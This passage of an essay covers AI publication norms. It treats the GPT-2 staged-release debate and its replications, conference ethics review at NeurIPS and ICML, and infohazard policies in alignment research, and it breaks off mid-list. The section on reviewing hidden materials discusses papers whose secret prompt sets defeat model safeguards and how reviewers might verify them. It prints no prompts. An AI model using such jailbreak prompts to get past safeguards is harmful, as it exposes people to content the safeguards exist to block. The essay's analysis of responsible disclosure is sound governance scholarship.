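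Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of the online magazine The Gradient, made the fullest argument for release in the magazine's *OpenAI* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, but a forged photograph loses most of its power once everybody knows photographs can be forged. He therefore argued that the best defence against GPT-2 was to make its abilities as widely known as possible. Zhang also wanted other researchers to be able to check remarkable claims. He thought OpenAI's reputation would protect it from doubt this time, but it had earned that reputation with work others could inspect. He would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date.

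### The defence

In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, Ryan Lowe answered the sceptics as someone who had tried to build similar systems. Lowe was a doctoral student at McGill University and had been an intern at OpenAI in 2017. In late 2016 he had searched his own dialogue model's output for a single plausible sentence, so GPT-2's unicorn story shocked him. He argued that governments already paid thousands of people to write biased comments, and that a program that wrote them well would let governments produce far more. It would also let groups that could not afford the staff produce them.

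Lowe conceded that outsiders could not rule out the charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity and had to take it at its word. He found this easy because he knew many of the people involved, but, as with MIRI, that did not help outsiders. Lowe thought the questions deserved an answer even if OpenAI's motives were bad. He wanted the field to hold a public workshop to set standards for releasing research, perhaps including a safety checklist for authors, and was disappointed that prominent researchers had responded with sarcasm.

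Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied to Zhang in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He worried more about astroturfing, or faking grassroots support, than about long fake articles. When somebody flooded an American regulator with comments against net neutrality, people spotted the fakes by their near-identical wording, but a language model could write a different comment each time.

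Zelikman also doubted that people could adapt to fake text as they had to fake photographs. Pictures usually support a claim that somebody has made in words, so people can manage without trusting them, but people communicate mostly through language. Websites could verify every user, but users would lose their anonymity. Readers could trust only people they knew, but this would create echo chambers. Zhang's argument shows that awareness reduces the damage from a deceptive technology, but it leaves out the harm done when people must also doubt honest text.

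Zelikman expected someone to put an equivalent model online within a few months, but he supported OpenAI because he thought the field should practise on a case with limited consequences before a serious one arrived. Anandkumar's objection does little to weaken this argument, since the practice can be useful even if it doesn't stop people from getting this particular model.

### The people who rebuilt it

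Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had wanted to study GPT-2. According to Shevlane, OpenAI offered them a demonstration of the second or third largest model, without the weights or control over how it picked words. The lack of control mattered because OpenAI's method chose only among the most likely next words, which leaves a pattern that detectors can easily find, and a real propagandist would choose words differently.

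Zellers's team built its own model, Grover, in under two months and announced it in late May. They designed it to write fake news and trained programs to detect its output. They published the code but at first gave the largest version only to researchers who asked by email, and Zellers looked up their names on Google. He thought withholding such models was more dangerous than releasing them, because defenders would have no way to counter one built by an adversary.

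In June, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the full model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had taught himself machine learning in his free time. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that whenever he ran short of computing power, he told the team behind a Google research programme, which usually gave him what he needed. He valued the computing power at about $43,000.

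Jack Clark of OpenAI called Leahy and described how governments used disinformation, which only partly persuaded him. Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI, who told him that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm but was concerned about the precedent. Shlegeris thought future labs would need to be able to say they were unsure about a system and wanted more time, without others mocking them or rushing to overtake them. Leahy changed his mind at once, because he did not want to become famous as the first person to break such a norm. His model also turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2, though he argued in *Addendum* that even a poor model might help someone make a better one.

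Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published their version of GPT-2 in August, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter model. They had adapted Grover's code with few changes, and on most tests their model fell between OpenAI's two largest. Neither had a background in language modelling, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. They too had wanted to study GPT-2 and failed to get it. They had emailed some of its authors for technical advice and received no reply, and they did not consult OpenAI's policy staff before publishing. Gokaslan and Cohen's *OpenGPT-2* (2019) estimated that training cost about $50,000 and argued that large language models were the best available way to counter generated text.

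The software company Salesforce followed in September with CTRL, a slightly larger model that users could steer towards a chosen style or subject. Its chief scientist, Richard Socher, had first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. He now said that they were dangerous and that defenders therefore needed access to them. Salesforce also consulted the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together, and cited the consultation as an alternative to governing itself. The Partnership's staff supplied a list of questions but made no recommendation, and Salesforce kept its answers confidential.

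### Does replication make withholding pointless?

Outsiders could rebuild GPT-2, as the critics had said, but the public had to wait longer for it than they predicted. No one published a comparable model for six months. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had already replicated GPT-2, so several teams evidently could have published a model but had not. The start-up Hugging Face said it would release nothing larger until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger but still followed OpenAI's schedule. Nvidia trained a model more than five times as large as GPT-2 but published only the code. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success that delayed access for malicious users by about four to seven months.

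Choices made within the field also made GPT-2 easier to replicate, so researchers who said that somebody would inevitably rebuild it were partly predicting what their colleagues would do. Leahy and the Brown students relied on free computing from Google, which wanted papers that promoted its chips, which competed with Nvidia's. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the team at Google had asked for a quiet release. The Brown students also had Grover's code, which Zellers might not have written if OpenAI had given him proper access.

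But these choices were hard to influence. OpenAI needed every capable group to cooperate, and persuading one student took two long conversations. Gokaslan thought a patient person could train such a model for under $10,000. The argument from replication is fairly strong at that price, but it weakens as training gets more expensive.

### What the follow-up research found

Between releases, OpenAI had outsiders study the models under contracts that barred them from sharing what they received. In April, a member of OpenAI's policy team warned that they were nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions. Only four research groups took part in the partnership that OpenAI described in August.

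Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, tested whether readers believed text generated by GPT-2. In one group, 72% judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the generated articles, as a propagandist would, so the result reflects human selection as well as the model's output. In a later survey, people gave the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

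OpenAI cited the small difference between the 774-million-parameter model and the full model as a reason to release the full one. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. The public already had the smaller model, but a lab that only compares each new version with the last can release a great deal in small steps without ever deciding whether the total is acceptable. In August, OpenAI had said that the research on readers' trust made it generally more cautious.

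Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each. This showed that extremists could use GPT-2, but not that any had. In its own monitoring, OpenAI found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no strong evidence of actual misuse. The company acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

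Detection was less reliable than Zellers had hoped. OpenAI's best program caught about 95% of the full model's text, but even at that rate, most flagged posts can be genuine if few posts are fake. In an illustrative case, a language model wrote 1% of a website's million posts, and the detector catches 95% of these fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine posts. It then flags 9,500 fakes and 49,500 genuine posts, so only about 16% of the flagged posts are fake. If it were right 99.9% of the time on both fake and genuine posts, 91% of the flagged posts would be fake. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. It also found that text from larger models was harder to detect, and that further training a model on a particular kind of text made detection harder still.

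### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

Both sides borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its policy "responsible disclosure", security researchers' term for warning a software maker before publicizing a flaw. Its critics replied that hiding a weakness doesn't make anyone safe. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether either argument applies to AI. They considered only deliberate misuse and set aside the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth.

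Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication gives attackers little if they would discover the knowledge themselves or get it from one another. It also gives them little if they can't understand the work or lack the other things they need to use it. The attackers who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the researcher publishes. A new insight mostly helps strong teams that had just missed it, code helps weaker ones, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

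Publication helps defenders if they did not already know about the danger and if it leads more people to work on it. But it protects nobody unless there is a good defence that people can adopt at a reasonable cost. The researcher then compares the two effects for each possible form of release. The greater the potential harm, the more is at stake either way.

The comparison often favours disclosure for software flaws, but AI misuse tends to exploit how people deal with one another, which a software update cannot change. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a gang that imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's useful habit of recognising each other by voice. The table sets out the comparison for software and applies the same questions to GPT-2.

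| Question | A typical software flaw | GPT-2's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, since flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries | Governments could train their own; small groups would find it harder |
| Could attackers use it? | Sometimes immediately, with ready-made attack code | Yes, though the original model was hard to steer |
| Does publication tell defenders something new? | Often, because programs have many hidden flaws | A little, since the February announcement had already raised the alarm |
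| Is there an effective defence? | Usually a complete fix within weeks | Detectors that miss some fakes and may flag honest writers |
| Is it cheap to spread? | Yes, by automatic update | No, platforms must run detectors and readers must change their habits |

Given these answers, releasing the weights probably helped attackers somewhat more than defenders. The people in the Goldilocks zone were spammers and small propaganda groups, while big platforms such as Facebook employed AI researchers who could build detectors without OpenAI's help. Academic work on detection benefited from the weights, but its results were modest. The framework has no numbers, so it can indicate the direction of the effect but not its size, which may have been close to zero for a model as unreliable as GPT-2.

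EFF had noticed the same flaw in the analogy a year earlier. OpenAI had no software maker to warn, because the weakness lay in society as a whole. Since no fix was on the way, EFF concluded that delay was useless. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded, for the same reason, that publication does less good than people assume. EFF's conclusion follows if attackers will soon have the technology anyway, while Shevlane and Dafoe's follows if withholding can keep it from many of them.

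They deliberately exclude the argument that another academic group will soon publish the same thing. In their view, researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This keeps researchers from using one another as an excuse. The advice is good for setting a norm but less useful for predicting what one lab's restraint will achieve, because other groups may not follow.

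They also advise researchers to judge the whole line of models that will follow from a paper. GPT-2 was hard to steer, which led some critics to dismiss it as a tool for disinformation, but Grover and CTRL largely removed that weakness within seven months.

### What the missing flood of fake text shows

The widespread misuse that people had feared did not follow the full release in November either. This is good evidence that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous, although well-made fakes would be difficult to notice. It also suggests that the more alarming press coverage was exaggerated. Critics brought up the episode again in 2026 when Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos.

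GPT-2 seems to have caused little harm, but this is only weak evidence that OpenAI was wrong to wait. OpenAI had claimed only that misuse was possible and that it was unsure, and a precaution against an uncertain danger can be reasonable even if the danger turns out to be small. But the lack of harm can't be credited to the staged release either, since by November anyone could download comparable models from other groups and no good defence was ready. There seems to have been little harm for the delay to prevent.

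The staged release had mixed results. Over the following year, Google, Microsoft and Facebook each withheld some model or code on grounds of risk, so OpenAI did change what large companies considered normal. But the companies did this quietly, and Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers involved. OpenAI's employees attributed some of the restraint at Nvidia and elsewhere to fear of bad publicity. OpenAI had wanted labs to discuss such decisions openly. Instead, companies grew used to withholding models and outsiders could not examine their reasons, which was closer to what EFF had predicted.

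There was less progress on shared rules. In March 2019 the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner where researchers and managers discussed whether companies should check papers for possible misuse before publishing them, but they did not agree.

OpenAI's most avoidable mistake was giving so few researchers access to GPT-2. Zellers's team and the Brown students wanted to study the model and rebuilt it when they couldn't get access. Their work then made it harder for OpenAI to withhold the full model. OpenAI could not easily share the weights, because it did not trust university labs to keep them secure. With GPT-3 in 2020, it gave outsiders structured access. GPT-3 was also far more expensive to train, so a little help from Google was no longer enough for students to rebuild the model.

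## Ethics review at machine learning conferences since 2020

In 2019 nobody had settled who should judge whether AI research was too harmful to publish, and companies had not agreed on checks of their own. The big conferences were an obvious alternative because they already reviewed thousands of papers a year and researchers needed their acceptances to get jobs. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most prestigious, began asking authors to discuss the harm their work might do.

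A conference that rejects a paper cannot remove its preprint, and NeurIPS lets authors post preprints under their own names during review. When authors do this, the ethics review comes after the information has spread, but it can still change how they describe their work and which files they release with it.

### What researchers wanted in 2019

In September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues ran the survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, mostly in 2018, and 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions.

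In the survey, 59% of respondents agreed that firms, governments and universities should practise "pre-publication review" (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). The survey defined this as a strong norm or policy of holding informed and serious discussions about the ethics of publishing. Respondents could therefore agree and still object to any decision to withhold research. The question also concerned institutions that do research, not the conferences that select papers.

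The survey then asked how openly researchers should share seven parts of their work, on a scale from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". The top of the scale was chosen by 84% of respondents for a high-level description of the methods, but by only 22% for the trained model. On average, respondents thought that researchers should almost always share their results and detailed methods, and that sharing code, training data and models should be encouraged but not required. Each person saw three of the seven parts, so at most about 225 people rated each one. The sampling error is around five percentage points, which is far too small to explain the gap between 84% and 22%.

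By this standard, OpenAI's first announcement of GPT-2 was less of a breach than the reaction suggested. OpenAI had described its method but withheld the largest models, and most respondents did not think researchers must always share their models. A large majority did think researchers must always share a general description of their work, which MIRI had not done for most of its own.

Respondents who knew more about AI safety were more likely to support review before publication, as were those who wanted the field to give safety a higher priority. This fits the idea that people's views on openness depend partly on the dangers they expect. But Zhang and colleagues defined AI safety broadly enough to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, so the 15% who called themselves very familiar with it were not all worried about catastrophe. Many respondents outside this group also supported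 safety work, and 68% of all respondents wanted it to have a higher priority.

Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the views of academic and industry researchers on sharing. If that is right, companies keep more secret because of their policies and commercial interests, not because their researchers value openness less. The evidence is only moderately good. The survey was small enough that it could have missed a modest difference. It sampled people who publish at conferences, so it probably underrepresents those who work on products. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to be academics, and their work was less cited. They answered three years before ChatGPT, when few had used a model that could do much harm.

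When surveyed, researchers most trusted non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, ahead of every company and government listed. This result favoured conferences as a place for ethics review.

### Impact statements and four rejections

For its 2020 conference, NeurIPS required every submission to include a statement of broader impact, in a separate section that did not count towards the page limit. The conference also recruited ethics advisers to review papers that caused concern, and then rejected four papers on ethical grounds, according to Zhang and colleagues. It had received more than 9,400 full submissions, so the rejection rate on these grounds was about one in 2,350. This low rate could mean that very few papers were harmful or that reviewers missed most of the harmful ones. The rate also excludes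 papers that authors improved or never submitted because they had to write a statement.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), based partly on two workshops with the Partnership on AI, welcomed the requirement and proposed it for all conferences. But it warned that the statements could become an "ethics stamp" on poorly conceived research if authors wrote them only to avoid rejection. By the time authors submit a paper, they have spent months on the work and have a strong incentive to judge it harmless. The institute wanted researchers to write down a project's expected effects before starting it, and reviewers to demand more of riskier papers.

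It also proposed a record of papers that conferences had rejected because of their risk. Authors could use the record to learn what conferences considered too risky, and outsiders could check whether reviewers were consistent. NeurIPS has kept the process more private. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) promises not to label flagged submissions publicly, and lets authors whose papers are accepted decide whether to publish their ethics reviews. This spares authors a public accusation over what may be a misunderstanding, but it also makes the process hard to study, because outsiders can read mainly the reviews that authors chose to publish.

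### From statements to checklists

The separate statement lasted one year. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explained that authors had asked for more guidance and more freedom in how they discussed these matters. Beygelzimer and her colleagues, the program chairs who ran that year's selection of papers, replaced the statement with a list of questions about reproducibility, limitations, research ethics and possible harm to society. The list built on a reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS had introduced in 2019 with a policy on submitting code.

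Authors could now discuss harm wherever it fitted best. The discussion counted towards the page limit, which rose from eight pages to nine, so it competed with the results for space. The chairs told reviewers to accept "no" as an answer to some questions and to reward authors for being open about possible harm. Otherwise authors might stay silent about a danger, because an unfriendly reviewer could use the admission to argue for rejection but might not notice the omission.

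A checklist still depends on authors answering honestly and thoughtfully. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes an attempt to help them with a language model that checks submissions against the conference's standards and shows the results only to the authors. Such software can plausibly spot a missing error bar or an answer that contradicts the paper, but a harm the authors never thought of is much harder to find.

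NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) added a code of ethics as a minimum standard for all papers. This gave reviewers a common text to apply, whereas in 2020 they had relied mostly on the authors' own reflections.

### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS (2026) requires a checklist of 16 questions, and papers submitted without it are rejected unread. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify each answer in a sentence or two. Reviewers who suspect, but are not sure, that a paper breaches the ethics code can send it to ethics reviewers. Each ethics reviewer takes up to five papers, mostly within two weeks in July. The ethics reviewers comment on the risks and suggest ways to reduce them, and the authors can reply.

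The NeurIPS (2026) main track handbook allows only the program chairs to reject a paper on ethical grounds, and only in extreme cases. When they have done so, they have usually sent the authors detailed guidance and invited them to resubmit. The conference has a few firm limits, including a ban on research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. If a paper merely omits discussion of how others could misuse its method, the reviewer can raise this without an ethics review, and the conference may ask for a revision or reject the paper.

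ICML still uses impact statements, which do not count towards its eight-page limit. ICML's *Research Ethics* adapts the NeurIPS code and asks authors to discuss risks directly connected with their methods, data or applications. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the third large conference, has the loosest rules. It describes its code of ethics as non-prescriptive guiding principles, and its guide for authors makes a reproducibility statement optional.

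NeurIPS has stricter rules for its Evaluations and Datasets track, which publishes tests of AI systems and the data for them. The table compares that track with the main tracks of NeurIPS and ICML.

| | NeurIPS main track | NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets | ICML main track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Encouraged; authors may decline unless it is central to the paper | Compulsory for benchmark suites, software tools and data generators | Encouraged, and counts in the decision |
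| Files shown to reviewers | Reviewers keep them confidential | Authors must publish data and code by the final deadline | Become public if the paper is accepted |
| Risky models or data | Authors should add safeguards, such as terms of use or filters | Restricted access to data in exceptional cases | No separate release rule; refers to the NeurIPS code |

None of this addresses the risk of speeding up AI progress, which worries many AI safety researchers more than misuse. Under the NeurIPS checklist, authors who improve image generators should mention deepfakes, but those who find a better general method for training neural networks need not. ICML similarly does not require authors to fully address speculative uses of general-purpose methods. This is sensible, since otherwise every paper would carry the same list of remote harms. But Bostrom's development hazard comes from general methods,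 and an alignment paper that also greatly advanced capabilities could pass review without any comment on that effect. A researcher who shares MIRI's concerns would get little help from a conference in deciding whether to submit.

### Where the rules conflict

In its code of ethics, NeurIPS asks authors to control who can use models with a high risk of misuse. In the next item, it asks them to make code, weights and settings accessible so that outsiders can examine them. Both requests are reasonable, but authors cannot restrict a model's weights and also make them available to everyone, and the code of ethics does not say which request takes priority.

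The review forms contain the same conflict. ICML (2026) tells reviewers that poor reproducibility and incompletely addressed ethical considerations are both grounds for a score of 2 out of 6, and the NeurIPS form is similar. A paper may therefore lose marks on ethics for publishing a set of dangerous prompts, or on reproducibility for withholding it. The outcome could depend on whether the reviewer comes from the AI safety community.

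Withholding research on safety grounds is usually manageable in the NeurIPS main track, since authors can decline to release code and explain why. It is harder in the Evaluations and Datasets track, a natural place for safety benchmarks. Under that track's guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026), reviewers should check that they can open a dataset without asking its authors personally. Under the same guidelines, a paper may need an ethics review if, for example, it publishes a dataset for testing child-safety guardrails without suitable access controls.

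In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2026) lets authors restrict access only if the restriction serves the public good and the access procedure is quick, open to a large section of the public and certain to last for many years. Its model is PhysioNet, a medical data service whose users must first learn how to handle patient data. Training works well for privacy, because most of the danger comes from careless users and training makes them more careful. It works less well for a collection of prompts that get models to explain how to build weapons, because someone who wants to misuse the prompts can also take the course.

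### Reviewing what the reviewer cannot see

Suppose a paper reports that a secret set of prompts defeats a model's safeguards 80% of the time. Without the prompts, a reviewer cannot tell whether the authors kept only those that worked, or whether their scoring software counted refusals as successes. The reviewer must either take the authors' word or reject the paper and so punish them for caution. Review at these conferences is also normally double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. Ryan Lowe could trust OpenAI about GPT-2 because he knew the people there, but reviewers of an anonymous paper do not have that reason to trust its authors.

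NeurIPS lets authors withhold some materials. Its checklist says other researchers should have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results", even when the model is closed, and that access to a hosted model or detailed instructions may be enough. The rule had to be flexible because many papers study commercial models, and the companies that make them may publish little about them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023.

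Authors can share code and datasets with reviewers without making them public. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to share submitted code or use it for anything other than the review. If reviewers ask for code during the discussion, the authors may send an anonymised link to the area chair, who oversees the paper's review. For datasets, authors can use a private preview link or set up an account and give the reviewers its login details, which keeps the reviewers anonymous.

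But this anonymity prevents authors from looking up reviewers and deciding whom to trust, the way Rowan Zellers did with the people who asked for Grover. Only a confidentiality rule protects a file that might be dangerous. The preview links are also temporary, because the Evaluations and Datasets track can remove a paper whose dataset is not public by the final deadline. The links therefore help only authors who plan to publish their data eventually.

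Redaction avoids the problem of trust, but reviewers then see less. ICML (2026) says in its instructions to authors that it publishes the original manuscript and supplementary files of every accepted paper, so authors must remove anything hazardous before they submit and cannot show reviewers a full appendix and publish a censored one. NeurIPS gives authors more freedom to withhold material in its main track, where it strongly encourages them to publish code but does not always require it.

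The Evaluations and Datasets track also lets authors keep part of a test set private, usually so that developers can't train their models on the answers. A safety team could use the same rule to publish mild prompts and withhold severe ones. However, NeurIPS requires the public part to be the paper's main contribution, and results on mild prompts may be weak evidence of how models respond to severe ones.

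Reviewers could also check a secret collection of prompts by sampling it. If authors claim that 80% of their 500 prompts work, the area chair could pick 30 at random for a reviewer to try. If 24 of them work, the success rate for all 500 is probably between about 63% and 91%. That makes a gross exaggeration unlikely, though it doesn't confirm the exact figure, and the other 470 prompts stay secret. The area chair has to pick the sample because authors would be tempted to choose their best examples, as OpenAI did with GPT-2's samples. The reviewer also needs access to the model, so this method fails when the model itself is secret.

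When a model is withheld, authors can repeat the experiment on an open-weight model so that anyone can check the result, much as researchers could study the Brown students' copy of GPT-2 instead of OpenAI's. A successful repetition shows that the method works on at least one model, but it does not verify the numbers for the withheld model, which may have better safeguards or greater abilities. It can also reveal what the authors wanted to protect, because an attack that works on both models is just as useful to someone who learns it from the open version.

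## Information-hazard policies in alignment research, 2022 and 2023

Alignment researchers who worry that their work could advance AI capabilities have to decide whether to share an idea well before any paper reaches conference reviewers, sometimes within an hour of the idea coming up in conversation. In 2022 and 2023, some of them wrote rules for these decisions, while others argued that the community was calling far too many ideas "infohazards".

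Alignment researchers often used the term "information hazard" more narrowly than Bostrom had. The policy of Conjecture, a London alignment company, covered only information that could help others reach AGI sooner. Some forum writers began using "exfohazard" for knowledge that is safe for one person to have but dangerous once many people have it.

### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

Connor Leahy, who ran Conjecture, had rebuilt GPT-2 as a student in 2019 and then decided not to release it. Conjecture expected to find ways of making AI more capable during its alignment research. In 2022 it published its internal rules for handling such discoveries, partly so that outsiders could hold it to them and partly because it hoped to talk more freely with organisations that had similar rules.

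| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open the project further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals named in an access document | Agreement of every project member and the coordinator |
| Private | Particular groups, such as Conjecture and another alignment organisation | Agreement of every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nothing, and the company assumes it can never take the information back |

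Restricting access to a project was much easier than opening it up. Leahy was the coordinator and knew about every secret and private project. Anyone could ask him to start a project as secret, and he had to agree unless he could justify a refusal. Projects that could conceivably advance capabilities were to start as secret by default. For the trusted outsiders, Conjecture was considering people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI.

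The company kept secrets from most of its own staff because a leak becomes more likely as more people know a secret. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, independently of the others, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. If each has a 95% chance, it falls to 21%, and at 90% it falls to 4%.

Conjecture's list of presumed hazards included code and theories that make training faster, as well as news that the company was using, or was interested in using, a published technique for that purpose. Such news is an attention hazard in Bostrom's terms because it might lead others to try a technique that is already public.

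Jessica Taylor recalled that MIRI had told researchers not to ask one another about their projects. Conjecture allowed its employees to say that they had a secret project, and expected them to admit that they were following a secrecy policy if asked directly. But it advised them that it was usually easier and safer not to hint that a hazard existed.

Conjecture knew that secrecy would be hard on its staff, most of whom were young immigrants who socialised mainly with colleagues and talked mostly about work. Two colleagues volunteered as confidants, and the company considered telling a trusted friend the outline of each secret. It warned employees against bragging to romantic partners. It conceded that most ideas are valuable only when people share them: "99% of ideas are not solutions, they are brain food."

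In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023), Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues proposed rules for large AI developers. A review board drawn from a lab's safety and security teams would consider catastrophic risks, and researchers would fill in a questionnaire before publishing. Labs would store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories. The time stamps could let researchers prove later that they were first, so they would lose less by waiting to publish.

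### Keeping other people's secrets

Unlike a company's employees, researchers who merely post on the same forums cannot be dismissed for leaking. One proposal on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, asked researchers not to pass on information that its source considered hazardous, even if they found the worry absurd. Alignment researchers disagree widely about how AI could become dangerous, and nobody knows whose view is closest to the truth. If they all repeat whatever they personally consider harmless, either the real hazards get out or people stop talking to anyone who disagrees with them.

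The proposal made an exception for things people already knew or later worked out for themselves. Without it, a stranger could declare birds a hazard and oblige everyone he met not to mention them. One reader suggested making the exception gradual, so that someone who would have found the idea alone in a week would have to keep it secret for only a week. In practice, researchers would find it hard to know what they would have found alone, because hearing a secret can steer them towards rediscovering it.

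An early objection was that the rule would let any worried bystander veto discussion of someone else's work. The proposal's author replied that the rule bound people only to the person who had told them the secret. Critics then said that this was just the ordinary duty to keep a confidence. The author mostly agreed, but thought people break this kind of confidence more easily. People accept that a friend's private life belongs to the friend, but a hazard is a claim about the world, and someone who thinks the claim is false may feel free to ignore it.

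One forum member regularly declined to hear secrets after discussing the terms of confidentiality, because knowing the secrets made it impossible to answer honestly when people asked the reasons for a belief.

Others wanted much more secrecy. One post urged alignment researchers to publish almost no ideas about AI, arguing that they need to finish before capabilities researchers do and that nearly every insight helps capabilities researchers more because there are more of them. Its author admitted that there was no good place to share research privately and suggested that people keep it to themselves. When another researcher called for shared guidelines, a reader objected that the wider machine learning community should help write them, since much of the work was theirs. The researcher replied that she wanted to withhold information from that very community.

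### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed why a dangerous result is less safe when ten careful people know it than when only one does, even if all ten want only the common good.

Suppose ten people know a result that would do more harm than good if published. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe, and anyone who makes this mistake publishes. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. For N people who each have an independent probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Whether the result is published depends on the judgement of the most optimistic person, who is likely to be more optimistic in a larger group.

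The obvious remedy of letting any of the ten block publication could also suppress beneficial results. If a result would benefit the world and each person has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, the same calculation gives a 65% chance that at least one of them blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the same problem with the sign reversed, and compare it to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council.

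The table shows how the two errors change with the number of people who must agree.

| Votes needed to publish, out of ten | Chance that a harmful result gets out | Chance that the group withholds a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone can publish) | 65% | Almost zero |
| 3 | 7% | Almost zero |
| 6 (a majority) | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| 10 (anyone can block) | Almost zero | 65% |

A majority vote does very well here only because the ten people make their mistakes independently. If they read the same forums and trust the same experts, they will often make the same mistakes. If they always agreed, every rule in the table would give an error rate of 10%.

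Conjecture's rules are close to the bottom row, because one member of a private project could keep it from becoming public. Such a veto can still be sensible if publishing a harmful paper, which nobody can undo, is much worse than withholding a useful one. However, people are more likely to learn from wrongly publishing a paper, because they may see the effects, than from wrongly withholding one.

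Discussion and voting don't work when people can't identify one another or when the information they would have to discuss is itself the hazard. For these cases, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that researchers treat their own optimism about publishing as a warning. A researcher could imagine that everyone else with the same result has decided against publishing, then ask whether publishing still looks like a good idea, or could imagine how a majority would vote.

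The main objection is that progress has often come from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a wider electorate might have supported him, and that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They also accept that more deference makes things worse when a community is already too timid. Beren Millidge thought alignment research had become too timid.

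### Millidge's case against the label

Millidge, who had worked at Conjecture, at first supported keeping hazardous ideas secret. By 2023, he had come to oppose it from experience, except in rare cases. He thought secrecy misled people even though they were mostly acting in good faith.

He argued first that researchers greatly overestimate how dangerous their ideas are. Several times, someone told him of an idea that might substantially advance capabilities, and it had already been in the literature for years, with mixed results. People who think an idea is hazardous don't want to pursue it, so they skip the tedious search that would show whether it is new. They also don't test it, partly because colleagues look down on capabilities work. An idea that seems to be missing from the literature may still not be new, because academics rarely publish failures and several doctoral students may have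 already tried it.

Researchers cannot correct an idea they have not seen. Millidge compared this to a market where nobody can bet against an overpriced stock. A researcher who claims to have a hazardous idea seems both brilliant and responsible, and loses nothing if the idea is worthless. Status groups then form around the secrets, because people with access appear more trusted than those without it. Conjecture had tried to prevent this by declaring that access was no sign of status and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one did not, but Millidge thought such groups usually formed anyway.

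Secrecy can also protect leaders from questions. They can defend a decision by saying the reasons are too hazardous to share, or use secrecy rules to isolate employees and threaten whistleblowers. Millidge did not accuse any particular organisation of this. Ezell and Bucknall (2025) warn in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* that AI companies may have incentives to conceal or distort evidence about risk. They draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to sort such practices into four types.

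Millidge's broadest objection was that secrecy would make sense if a lone genius were going to solve alignment, but he expected the solution to need many people building on one another's work over a long time. Sharing ideas within a small trusted group would not be enough, because most of the people who will have the important insights are not in it yet. If physicists had shared their theories only among professors at a few elite universities, Einstein, then a patent clerk, could not have contributed. Millidge added that capabilities researchers already had more people, better feedback from experiments and complete freedom to share. Some safety researchers hesitated to pass around even public papers. Such secrecy put the safety field at a further disadvantage and signalled distrust of colleagues whose cooperation it would need.

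He proposed that people call an idea hazardous only if they had strong evidence for four things:

- it advances capabilities more than the median NeurIPS paper;
- it works on real systems at scale;
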